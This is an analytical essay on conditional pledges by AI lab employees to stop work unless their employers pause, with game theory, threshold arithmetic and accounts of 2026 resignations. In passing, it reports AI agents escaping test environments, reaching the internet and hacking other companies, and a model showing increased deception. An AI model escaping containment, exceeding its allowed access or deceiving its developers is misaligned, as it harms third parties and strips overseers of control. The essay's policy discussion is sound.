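# Pledges by AI lab employees to quit together if their employers refuse to pause

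## What a conditional pledge to quit is, and why it is discussed now

A conditional pledge to quit is a promise by an employee to resign, or to stop work, if enough colleagues make the same promise. Until then, the signer keeps working. Some people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control have proposed such a pledge for researchers at frontier labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI that train the most capable general AI models. They want the pledge to bring about a pause, which is a halt to work that makes those models more capable, either for a stated time or until a stated condition is met.

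A pledge's threshold is the number or share of signers it needs, and its trigger is the full set of conditions that puts it into effect. In the simplest design, signers stop work once the threshold is met, whatever the employer does. A pledge can also require that the employer has refused to pause, which makes it an ultimatum because management can keep its staff by pausing. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted online in May 2026, uses the simpler trigger and would have signers step away from capability work for a set number of months rather than resign. Such pledges are assurance contracts, agreements under which nobody has to contribute unless enough others have agreed to. Crowdfunding sites that charge backers only if a project reaches its target work the same way.

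### Letters, walkouts, resignations and company pauses

An open letter states a view and asks somebody else to act on it. In July 2026 more than a thousand lab employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) stressed that the letter asks for preparation, not a change of pace now. None of the signers promised to stop work. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Signing a letter with an employer's approval is weak evidence of what an employee would do against the employer's wishes.

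Letters, like pledges, let people see how many others agree with them. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who later left to start another lab, wrote beside his signature that the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Common knowledge is more than shared opinion, because each person also knows that the others agree, and knows that they know it too. Signers of a February 2026 letter about military uses of AI made a similar point when they wrote that the Pentagon's strategy of playing companies off against one another "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (Axios, 2026, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*). Unlike a letter, a pledge would also show what colleagues are prepared to give up.

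A walkout is a joint stoppage, such as a strike, by people who remain employees. In September 2026, roughly 14,000 security officers who guard the California offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies authorised a strike, according to their union. The News International reported in *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026) that the officers work for staffing agencies, not the labs, and that their dispute was about labour practices, not AI. People who strike expect to go back, whereas resignation ends the employment and, with it, most of the employee's leverage over the employer. A pledge to resign is therefore useful for bargaining mainly before it is triggered, while employees who pledge to walk out still have leverage afterwards.

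Some people have suggested that, instead of walking out with colleagues, an employee could act alone by staying in the job, refusing to do capability work and letting the company decide what to do about it. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* doubted that this would lead to many dismissals, arguing that a company would rather put up with a less useful employee than create a martyr.

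An individual resignation does not depend on anyone else leaving, as when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly in September 2026 over the dangers of AI. Someone who signs a conditional pledge, by contrast, stays in their job for the time being and may never have to quit.

When a company promises to pause, its management makes that decision and can reverse it. OpenAI paused training of its models after a security incident in July. In September, Altman told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. That promise was also conditional, but it depended on other companies, and two people with knowledge of the matter told the New York Times that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to pause together. In an employees' pledge, the staff decide when to stop and don't need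 their executives' agreement.

### Terms of employment at a frontier lab

Most American employees work at will, which means either side may end the job at any time without giving a reason, unless a law forbids the reason. This is the default in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. British law does not recognise at-will employment, so it does not apply to Google DeepMind's staff in London. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, while the three said they believed the real reason was their safety advocacy, in statements collected in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Proving the real reason for a dismissal helps an at-will employee in court only if a law prohibits that reason.

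Quitting can cost lab researchers a lot of money. Much of their pay comes as shares or similar equity that vests, or becomes theirs, in stages over several years, and anyone who leaves early normally forfeits the unvested part. Coxon left two months before his equity was due to vest, according to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*. A researcher whose shares have mostly vested gives up far less than one who joined recently. Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to list on the stock market within a year, which would make it much easier for employees to sell their shares. Researchers also have leverage because their skills are scarce. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, estimates that a good AI researcher is worth tens of millions of dollars and thinks the companies would be very reluctant to lose dozens at once.

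Some researchers' right to live in the United States also depends on their job. A worker on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled employees, needs an employer as a sponsor and has 60 days to find a new one after the job ends. The May proposal cites an estimate that about two thirds of the top AI talent in the United States was educated abroad. That figure overstates the number at risk, because many of them are now citizens or permanent residents. Still, if a large pledge took effect, the visa holders who lost their jobs would all be looking for sponsors in the same two months.

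### The collective problem

In a hypothetical team of forty people training a new model, twenty-five privately think the work should stop, and each would stop if the other twenty-four did. If one resigns alone, she loses her salary, her unvested shares and perhaps her visa. The lab hires someone else, and the model comes out on time or a little late. The other twenty-four can predict this, so they stay, and to an outsider the team looks content with its work.

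She may even have made things slightly worse. A commenter on the forum post *Do you work at an AI lab?*, who put the chance that AI kills everyone at over 50%, argued that a replacement would probably be almost as able and care far less about the danger. He thought it better for the worried researcher to stay until many employees could press for a pause together.

There is decent evidence that many employees share Coxon's worry and that some of them used to hide it. After he resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that his message was "what we've all been saying", and another that he had taken "the group chat public". Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the same newspaper that people had kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist or extreme. This is much weaker evidence that they would stop work, since people can agree with the message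 and still want their shares.

If each of the twenty-five would rather stop together than carry on together, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game, and reliable news that the others will stop is enough to make stopping the sensible choice. If each would instead like the others to stop while she keeps her own job, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone is then better off if all stop than if none do, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the rest decide. People in that position would sign a pledge but carry on working when it took effect, unless something punished those who broke it. Axios applied the term "prisoner's dilemma" to the labs, each of which risks defeat if it slows down alone. The case for a pledge rests on the hope that enough individual researchers are in an assurance game instead. Nobody can tell whether they are from the number of people who sign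 letters, so the May proposal sensibly begins with a survey asking lab employees which version of the pledge, if any, they would sign.

### Why the question arose in 2026

In May 2026 Google DeepMind's British staff voted to unionise, a first for a frontier lab according to Obsolete, a newsletter on AI. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared within days and drew 1,224 signatures, about 4% of all staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind by Andrew Trask's count, which thezvi reprinted, with Anthropic well ahead of the other two. Coxon resigned in September, and his posts drew more than 100 million views, according to *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential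 risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026). Serving colleagues backed him under their own names, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Employees at several labs met in encrypted chats and at private dinners to talk about organising, and some urged their executives to pause. In October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned, which Mowshowitz covered in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. By November Alexander was in touch with people organising lab staff and was publicly urging others to join them. Late that month Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* relayed an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that researchers and executives were divided over whether to keep developing the most advanced models.

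Such a pledge is also urgent because a threat to stop work has force only while the employer needs the workers, and these workers are trying to build systems that can do AI research. Obsolete argued in May that researchers are near the peak of their power and will be the first to lose their leverage if they succeed. Alexander thinks that AI systems that improve their own successors could start to make researchers obsolete as early as 2027. That date is a guess, but if it is roughly right, a pledge that takes three years to reach its threshold would come too late to be useful.

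### Whether such a pledge exists

As of December 2026, no pledge of this kind appears to be open for signature. The May proposal was a request for comments. Its writer could not lead the project at the time and offered it to anyone who wanted to take it on.

The closest existing thing to such a pledge is Spartacus, a web platform for conditional commitments that could host one. According to its project page on Manifund, a site where charitable projects raise money, it combines assurance contracts with anonymity to reduce the risk to the first people who sign. In an update there, its founder said that the platform would now prioritize coordination problems in AI safety and that he had applied for a grant on that basis in April 2026. The plans for Spartacus include private campaigns, so lab employees could in principle be collecting names there or somewhere similar without outsiders knowing.

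### The four positions

The threshold pledge competes with three other answers to the question of what a worried employee should do.

One option is to quit at once. Alexander named the wider strategy behind this SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", in an essay arguing against it. As he describes it, employees who take the danger seriously should leave regardless of their role or how their company compares with its rivals, and companies and countries should stop without waiting for the others. Mowshowitz replied in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

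Others would stay and do safety work. Mowshowitz summarizes Alexander as arguing that a global pause is the best outcome but probably will not happen, and that without one, a great deal will depend on how many people inside the companies understand the problem. By this argument, each such person who leaves makes the outcome without a pause worse.

The last position is to stay and organise. Alexander recommends this too, and points employees to the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which helps workers hold their companies to their safety commitments. The coalition uses concerted activity, the US labour-law term for two or more employees acting together. The law protects such action when it concerns their working conditions. Pamela Mishkin, the former OpenAI employee who announced the coalition in September, encouraged those who remained to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

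People mix these positions. In December Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, argued in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* for more staff who object loudly from the inside and sometimes quit in public. A threshold pledge also mixes them, because its signers have to keep their jobs until it is triggered. Until enough colleagues join, a safety researcher who signs can continue doing safety work, but a capabilities researcher continues building the systems she has promised to stop building.

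## The case for a pledge that binds only when enough colleagues sign

The most detailed plan for such a pledge is still *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 proposal. Its writer took the idea partly from biologists' voluntary halt to work on mirror life. The plan starts with a survey of AI researchers. Earlier surveys had asked how worried they were, but this one would ask what they were prepared to do about it and, if they wouldn't sign a pledge, what was stopping them. Because taking part could put people's jobs at risk, the writer expected to need approval from an institutional review board, which checks the ethics of research on human subjects, and therefore to need a university or think tank as a partner.

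If the survey found a wording that enough people could accept, a website would collect signatures. Each signer would promise to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months, provided that at least N employees at each frontier lab signed too. The writer left both numbers open. The provisional list has seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI and two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signers would give their real names and prove where they worked, which is a hard problem, and the site would publish the names only if every lab reached N. Until then it would show a running count for each lab under a label such as "Org. A", so that signers could see how close the pledge was to taking effect and plan for it.

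To walk away, a signer could take holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, or walk out against company policy. She could also come in but do only safety work, though whether her employer would legally have to tolerate that is a separate question. Because the number of signers alone triggers the stoppage, they would have to stop even if management had just agreed to everything they wanted.

The safety-work option needs a definition that the proposal doesn't give. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists better reward models, which score a model's behaviour during training, among the company's alignment measures. A better reward model can make the trained model both safer and more capable, so two honest signers could disagree about whether building one breaks the pledge.

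The writer calls revocation a minor logistical issue. Signers could withdraw if their circumstances changed, and should withdraw if they left the lab they had signed for. But revocation matters more than that, because if the count is public, a nervous signer can watch the total climb and drop out a few names short of N. Colleagues can't rely much on a promise that people can leave on the last day. Organisers could allow free withdrawal until a lab reaches, say, 90% of N and refuse it afterwards. They would also have to keep counting any signers the employer dismissed. Otherwise a company that worked out who had signed could push the total back down by firing them.

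According to the proposal, every stage would be useful even if the stoppage never happened. The survey would identify barriers that safety organisations could then try to remove. An unfinished pledge would impress the public and governments more than an open letter, because the signers have offered to make a sacrifice. Too few signatures would be evidence against letting the industry regulate itself, since they would show that researchers are reluctant to act. This last claim is too convenient, because no result could count against the project if many signatures prove that researchers are alarmed and few prove that government must step in. A minister shown thirty names from a lab with thousands of staff might reasonably conclude that the staff are not very worried.

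### What the threshold changes

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pause is worth 10 to each researcher, and that she loses 4 by joining a mass walkout or 6 by leaving alone. If she leaves alone, no pause follows and she ends up at −6. If everyone leaves, she gets 10 − 4 = 6. If everyone leaves except her, she gets the pause without losing anything and ends up at 10. Without a pledge, staying is therefore better for her whatever the others do: she gets 0 rather than −6 if they stay, and 10 rather than 6 if they leave. So everyone stays and gets 0, although each would have got 6 if they had all left together.

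A threshold pledge removes the −6, because nobody stops work until enough people have signed. Her choice then looks like this, assuming that signers keep their word:

| What her colleagues do | She doesn't sign | She signs |
|---|---|---|
| Too few sign, even counting her | 0 | 0 |
| They are exactly one signature short | 0 | 6 |
| Enough sign without her | 10 | 6 |

Removing the −6 matters a good deal. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, imagined a town that must build a dike six feet high to keep out a flood, and whose residents all refuse, on principle, to leave their share of the work to others. Even these people will stay at home if each doubts that the rest will come, because nobody wants to waste effort on a dike that won't hold. The mayor can fix this by announcing that work will start only if enough people turn up. A plain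 threshold may likewise be all that lab employees need if they are in an assurance game.

A conditional pledge is much less likely to persuade people who are happy to let others make the sacrifice. In the bottom row, not signing is better by 4. Signing is better only in the middle row, which is rare. If 300 employees each sign with probability 0.4 and the threshold is 100, the chance that exactly 99 of her 299 colleagues sign is about 1 in 400. A researcher who considered only her own payoff would weigh a tiny chance of gaining 6 against a near certainty of losing 4, and she wouldn't sign. Organisers could make every signature decisive by requiring all 300, but then a single refusal would stop the pledge from taking effect.

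The top row shows a different problem, which is that a threshold makes the good outcome possible but not likely. If nobody else is going to sign, signing gains her nothing, and if it carries even a small risk, such as her manager finding out, she does better not to sign. If everyone reasons this way, nobody signs, and their pessimism proves correct. For a contract that needs all of 25 people to agree, Tabarrok counted the Nash equilibria, which are outcomes that no single person can improve on by changing only her own choice. There are more than 33 million, and the dike gets built in just one of them. If agreeing has even a slight downside, only two remain, one in which everyone agrees and one in which nobody does.

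A pause may also be worth much less than 10 to some researchers. Lab employees own shares, so they have something to lose when their company stops, as *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* points out in its title. Someone who would lose more on her shares than the added safety is worth to her will not sign at any threshold. One commenter there suggested that the labs buy the shares back.

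### Paying people whose pledge fails

To prevent the outcome in which nobody signs, Tabarrok proposed paying the people who agreed if the plan falls through. He called this a dominant assurance contract. *Making Markets Work Better* (Cato Unbound, 2017) gives his simplest example. Ten people each value a public good at $100, and it costs $800 to provide. An organiser offers to provide it if all ten agree to pay $80, and promises $5 to everyone who agreed if anybody refuses. A person who expects someone else to refuse should agree, because she will collect $5. A person who expects the other nine to agree should agree too, because she will get something worth $100 for $80. Agreeing is therefore the better choice whatever the others do, which game theorists call a dominant strategy.

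In the walkout example, a bonus of 1 for signers of a failed pledge would raise the 0 in the top right of the table to 1. Nobody signing would then no longer be a stable outcome, because anyone who expected the pledge to fail could sign and collect the bonus. The bonus doesn't change the bottom row, where an employee still gets 6 for signing and 10 for letting the others sign. Tabarrok's proof that agreeing is dominant depends on requiring everybody to agree. With a lower threshold, he found, just enough people agree and the rest benefit without agreeing. A pledge with a threshold of 100 needs only 100 strikers, but the contract doesn't determine which employees they will be.

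The bonus can also be very expensive. Tabarrok worked out what happens when the organiser doesn't know how much each person values the good. If the values are spread evenly and the group is large, the most profitable contract requires about half the group to sign, succeeds about half the time, and carries a bonus roughly as large as the price. In a large group, one person's signature almost never decides the result, so signing is a bet in which she wins the bonus if the contract fails and pays the price if it succeeds. At even odds, the bonus has to match the price. If she thinks the contract is 99% likely to succeed, the bonus has to be about 99 times the price. Small bonuses are enough only when people expect the contract to fail, and the organiser has to pay the bonuses if it does. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion about how much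 money the method could raise, because organisers can rarely identify many people who value the good above some minimum.

A researcher would lose salary, forfeit shares and risk dismissal. Suppose this costs each signer $200,000, 100 people must sign at each of seven labs, and signers think success and failure equally likely. The bonus would then have to be about $200,000, and if the pledge failed by one signature, the funder would owe 699 people about $140 million. One forum commenter proposed a far cheaper bonus of $500 per signer, paid if fewer than 90% of the engineers at certain labs agreed to quit. That might make up for the bother of signing, but not for much risk of being found out.

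A bonus would also attract engineers who are sure the pledge will fail and sign only to collect the money, never intending to stop work. In Tabarrok's model the organiser can enforce the contract and collect the price from everyone who agreed, but making somebody walk out is much harder. Organisers could ask each signer for a deposit and keep it if she carried on working, though that would put off cautious people too. Every payment also leaves a record that connects a named employee to the pledge.

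Experiments support the basic idea. Cato Unbound reported a 2017 test by Cason and Zubrickas in which the bonus increased the provision of public goods. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok, who has since worked with both men, says the laboratory results bear him out. *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services through Contracts* tested assurance contracts in a pilot field experiment on raising money for farmers. Participants in all this work were contributing money towards a shared good, so it is still a guess whether a bonus would persuade somebody to risk her career.

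### How many signatures, and at how many labs

If 300 employees each sign with probability 0.4, the average result is 120 signatures. The chance of success depends heavily on where the organisers put the threshold:

| Signatures required | Chance of reaching them |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99% |
| 110 | 89% |
| 120 | 52% |
| 130 | 13% |
| 140 | 1% |

Raising the threshold from 100 to 140 takes the pledge from almost certain to succeed to almost certain to fail, but only because the calculation assumes that each person decides independently, with a known probability of 0.4. Colleagues read the same news and talk to each other, so their decisions are likely to be linked. Suppose that after some incident the whole staff is equally likely to be cautious, in which case each person signs with probability 0.3, or angry, in which case each signs with probability 0.5. The average is still 0.4, but a threshold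 of 100 now succeeds about 56% of the time and one of 140 about 44%. Organisers who can't tell which mood the staff are in gain much less from fine-tuning the threshold, which is a good reason to run the survey first.

An average of 40% is also generous. Signing "Pacing the Frontier" required no sacrifice, yet only about 4% of staff signed. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list of signatories made on 28 July, shows 1,134 signatures. Almost a quarter of them (267) were anonymous, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter. At a rate of 4%, a group of 300 would produce twelve signatures. Researchers may be more willing to sign than staff as a whole, but their signing rate would have to be about ten times as high to match the example.

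Requiring N signatures at every lab makes success even less likely. If each of seven labs independently has an 80% chance of reaching the threshold, the chance that all seven do is only 21% (0.8^7). For a 50% chance overall, each lab would need a chance of about 91%. Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic, because an event such as the Hugging Face attack alarms people at every lab at once. If the seven always succeeded or failed together, the overall chance would be 80%.

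The assumption that the labs are equally likely to succeed is harder to defend. If six have an 80% chance and the seventh has 10%, the chance that all seven succeed falls below 3%. The May proposal predicts that Chinese researchers would face more government scrutiny and penalties beyond losing a job, so the seventh lab could easily be Alibaba or DeepSeek. It also raises the question of whether a version without them would be worthwhile. Leaving both out and keeping 80% for the other five gives 33%.

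The argument for including employees of every lab is that the labs are racing. A commenter on the proposal estimated that the companies he trusted least were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long stoppage would need people from xAI to take part. Another forum commenter supposed that Meta's engineers aren't worried about safety and won't sign anything. In his account, DeepMind's engineers think their lab is more responsible than Meta and don't want to let Meta take the lead, OpenAI's feel the same way about both of those labs, and Anthropic's feel that way about all three, so each of these three groups believes that quitting would be irresponsible.

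Setting a threshold at every lab partly answers this, since nobody at Anthropic has to stop until N people at Meta have promised to stop too. But if the commenter is right about Meta, its threshold will never be met, and employees at the least worried lab can keep the pledge from taking effect anywhere by not signing.

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander proposes starting with two labs and a narrower refusal. He imagines OpenAI's managers ordering a switch to looped transformers, a harder-to-monitor model design, on the grounds that Anthropic will otherwise build one first. OpenAI's staff could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic built it. If they said yes, both groups could refuse without handing the lead to the other company. Alexander concedes that Meta or DeepSeek could still go ahead, but he thinks such a deal could give the industry a standard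 to rally around, or governments a place to start. If each lab has an 80% chance of success, both succeed 64% of the time. This version would achieve less than a seven-lab stoppage but is about three times as likely to happen, which seems a good trade for a first attempt.

### Adding the employer's refusal to pause

Signers do better under a pledge that takes effect only if the employer has refused to pause than under the May version. If management gives in, they get the pause without walking out, which is worth 10 to them instead of 6. If there is a 50% chance of that, signing is worth 8 on average, and the advantage of leaving it to others falls from 4 to 2. But people will sign hoping they never have to act, and managers may suspect this.

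AI companies have written promises of this shape themselves. A Carnegie Endowment primer calls them if-then commitments: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, then certain protections must be in place, and the company delays the model until they are. Much of the primer is about how to tell whether the "if" has happened and what would satisfy the "then". A pledge needs the same precision about the demand, the deadline, who judges compliance and how long the signers stay out. One possible wording is this:

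*Thirty days after 100 employees at each of the named labs have signed, I will stop all work that makes frontier models more capable, unless my employer has by then halted all training of models stronger than its best released model and committed to six months without it. A named outside evaluator will decide whether it has. I will return when the evaluator confirms a halt, or after three months if that comes sooner.*

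The thirty days give managers time to negotiate, but also time to finish a training run or look for the signers, so a longer deadline would be risky. Under the return clause, signers come back as soon as the company pauses, so it has a reason to give in on any day of the walkout. In the May text, signers stay out for "at least K months" whatever happens, so a company gains nothing by giving in once the walkout has begun. The three-month limit lets each signer work out beforehand the most pay she could lose.

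The pledge also needs terms for a company that says it will pause if its rivals do. In September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, executives were urging governments and rivals to restrain everyone, while the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause because China wouldn't join. Signers at several labs could present the same demand to every company on the same day. They could then accept "We will if they will" from one company if the others gave the same answer before the deadline, but would otherwise have to treat it as a refusal.

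### Whether the pauses of 2026 would have counted

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in the second half of 2026, so the wording can be tested on real cases. OpenAI said in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), dated 20 July, that it had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that its tests had missed. After the Hugging Face attack, it also stopped reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Smaller training runs continued, as Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI later said that the pause "did not halt all research".

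If signers had demanded only that OpenAI "pause frontier training", its managers could have claimed in August that they already had. Some signers would have agreed, and others would have walked out. Under the wording above, OpenAI would have fallen short on both scope and length, because smaller runs continued and the company never committed to six months.

Anthropic is a harder case because a judge who relied on public statements would not have known in mid-August that it had stopped anything. That month it argued that it had no need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. On 31 August it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. It had also suspended its riskier reinforcement learning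 environments, the simulated tasks on which models train, for several weeks. Nolan (2026) reported this as the second pause by a leading lab. By then most of the training had resumed.

The stoppage was too narrow to satisfy a demand for a general halt. Anthropic separates pacing within a company, where managers choose safety over speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the field, which requires companies and governments to coordinate. It put its own measures in the first category and said it wanted a mechanism for the second as soon as possible. Signers would have to decide in advance whether a statement like that even partly meets their demand. It shouldn't, because a company can support coordination for years without stopping a single training run.

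OpenAI came closest to complying in September, when it stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October. The pause was broad enough to meet most demands about scope, but at eleven days it would satisfy only a pledge that set no minimum length.

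A pledge could instead demand a pause until the safeguards are good enough, but its effect would then depend on who decides when they are. OpenAI made that decision for itself in September. Three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they had found in its systems in an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

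The labs' own if-then commitments are another reason not to let the company be the judge. When the Carnegie primer appeared, Anthropic was promising to pause development whenever its protections fell behind its models. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's framework at the time of the primer barred further development of any model whose risk remained "critical" even with safeguards. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the critical level for cybersecurity, judged its own safeguards sufficient and went ahead with the release.

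The signers would often know better than anyone whether a training run had really stopped. But they would also be tempted to accept a weak pause, because it would let them keep their jobs. An outside evaluator has less reason to be lenient but can see only what the lab chooses to show it, so the pledge should count denying the evaluator access as a refusal to pause.

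## Quitting alone and in public, and the argument for staying

A researcher who signs a conditional pledge may keep building frontier models for years while the organisers look for more signatures. Some people think she should leave now, whether or not anyone follows her.

People who argue for quitting do so mainly on moral grounds. They say an employee who believes a project could well kill everyone shouldn't help with it, particularly as the people it might kill never agreed to the risk. Zvi Mowshowitz calls such work "deontologically evil", meaning wrong in itself and not just because of its results. He says he is not a deontologist and that people may sometimes have to do a slightly evil thing for a large benefit, but he thinks they should admit that this is what they are doing.

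The usual answer is that the engineer is replaceable, so the model will come out whether or not she helps. Mowshowitz rejects this as the old excuse that somebody else would do the evil thing anyway. The argument would also excuse her replacement and everyone else at the lab who could be replaced, leaving nobody responsible for what they build together.

The moral argument has less force against someone whose job is to make the models safer, since she can say that she is reducing the danger. The forum essay *What just happened?* disputes this, arguing that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has therefore lost most of its meaning. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, describes a related worry, although he argues for staying. A lab can't release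 a model it can't control, so methods that control today's models but would fail on much stronger ones may speed the lab up. They may also prevent the minor disaster that would have frightened governments into acting. These are good reasons to doubt some safety work, such as building better reward models, but much weaker reasons to doubt the value of testing models for deception and reporting the results.

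People who favour leaving also worry that waiting becomes an excuse. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, another forum essay, describes people at the labs who want status and persuade themselves that they must reach superintelligence first because they will do it most safely. Sincere colleagues pick up the same attitude from them. A threshold could offer similar comfort, because a researcher who has signed can feel that she has done her part, and if the count sticks at 60 out of 100 she never has to give anything up. An expiry date of, say, six months would help, because each signer would then have to decide whether to quit alone. Halberstadt similarly recommends that people about to join a lab announce in advance what would make them resign.

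### Coxon and Robinson

The other argument for quitting in public is that it makes a warning more believable to outsiders. When an AI company warns that its product could be catastrophically powerful, many people take the warning as advertising. Jacob Coxon tried to answer that suspicion when he left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote that the people building AI really do think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

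Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said he was leaving the industry. As The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, his complaint was that their safety work is inadequate to the pressure it operates under, not that it is fake. That is a harder charge for a company to answer, because hiring more safety researchers doesn't reduce the pressure. He also called on other staff to rethink what they were doing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

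Coxon was easier to believe because he had given up his Anthropic shares. He left before any of them had vested, and he told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (*Scoop*, 2026). Anthropic listed on the stock market in November, at about the time his first shares would have vested. Mowshowitz's newsletter for that week, *AI #195*, also mentions Coxon pledging to donate his equity. Since nothing from Anthropic had vested when he left, he presumably meant shares from his time at OpenAI.

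David Robinson left OpenAI in protest and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. In three and a half years at the company, he had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model releases and helped to draft the Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding whether a model is too risky to release, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. He argued that OpenAI's method of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards guarantees periodic failures, and that these failures grow as the models become more capable. He wanted AI developers to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slower planning.

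Robinson's essay mentioned extinction only as an extreme scenario, according to Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’*. He criticized the company's culture. He thought the remedy had to go deeper than particular rules or laws, and that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies. He also disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm, but insisted that the decision to speak was his own. Reports of his exit focus on his argument and don't mention what he gave up by leaving. He had been at the company for three and a half years, by which time employees have usually vested most of their first grant of shares, so he probably gave up less unvested equity than Coxon. But his inside knowledge of the safety process made him a better witness on whether it worked.

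### What the exits caused

The effect most safely credited to Coxon is his colleagues' reaction, because they were answering him directly. Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies from people still working at Anthropic more shocking than the resignation. Coxon's exit prompted the replies, but they also show that an employee can alarm the public without leaving.

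Coxon's post reached a huge audience, but a column in Fortune (2026) complained that yet another doomsday post had left the public anxious and unsure what to do next. Employees who sign a threshold pledge at least make a specific demand, that their employer pause.

In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asks why this warning spread when people had been saying much the same thing for some time. The events of that summer are probably part of the answer. PBS reported the resignation in the context of announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. "Pacing the Frontier" had also appeared six weeks before he left. Many lab employees were plainly worried already, and the public had fresh reasons to listen.

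It is much harder to show that either man changed what a company did. Anthropic had disclosed its August pauses a week before Coxon resigned. OpenAI halted training in September in response to a model's escape onto the internet. On 28 September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, reportedly said the reasons were poor results on alignment tests and more deception by the model. The uproar over Coxon may have made these decisions easier, but each had a separate cause that was enough to explain it. OpenAI had also resumed training two days before Robinson's essay appeared. Its spokesman conceded nothing to Robinson in his reply, which said that the company already pauses training or holds back models when it needs to and listed security improvements under way.

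There is also no good evidence that the exits influenced legislators. In *AI #189*, his newsletter from early October, Mowshowitz lists Robinson's resignation and a day of testimony in New York City among the signs of a "preference cascade", in which each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next. Officials arrange a day of testimony in advance, so Robinson's essay, published within days of it, can hardly have caused it. Coxon's resignation a month earlier could have contributed, as could the summer's break-ins, which Robinson cited as evidence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between Robinson's exit and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers.

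### Alexander's case for staying

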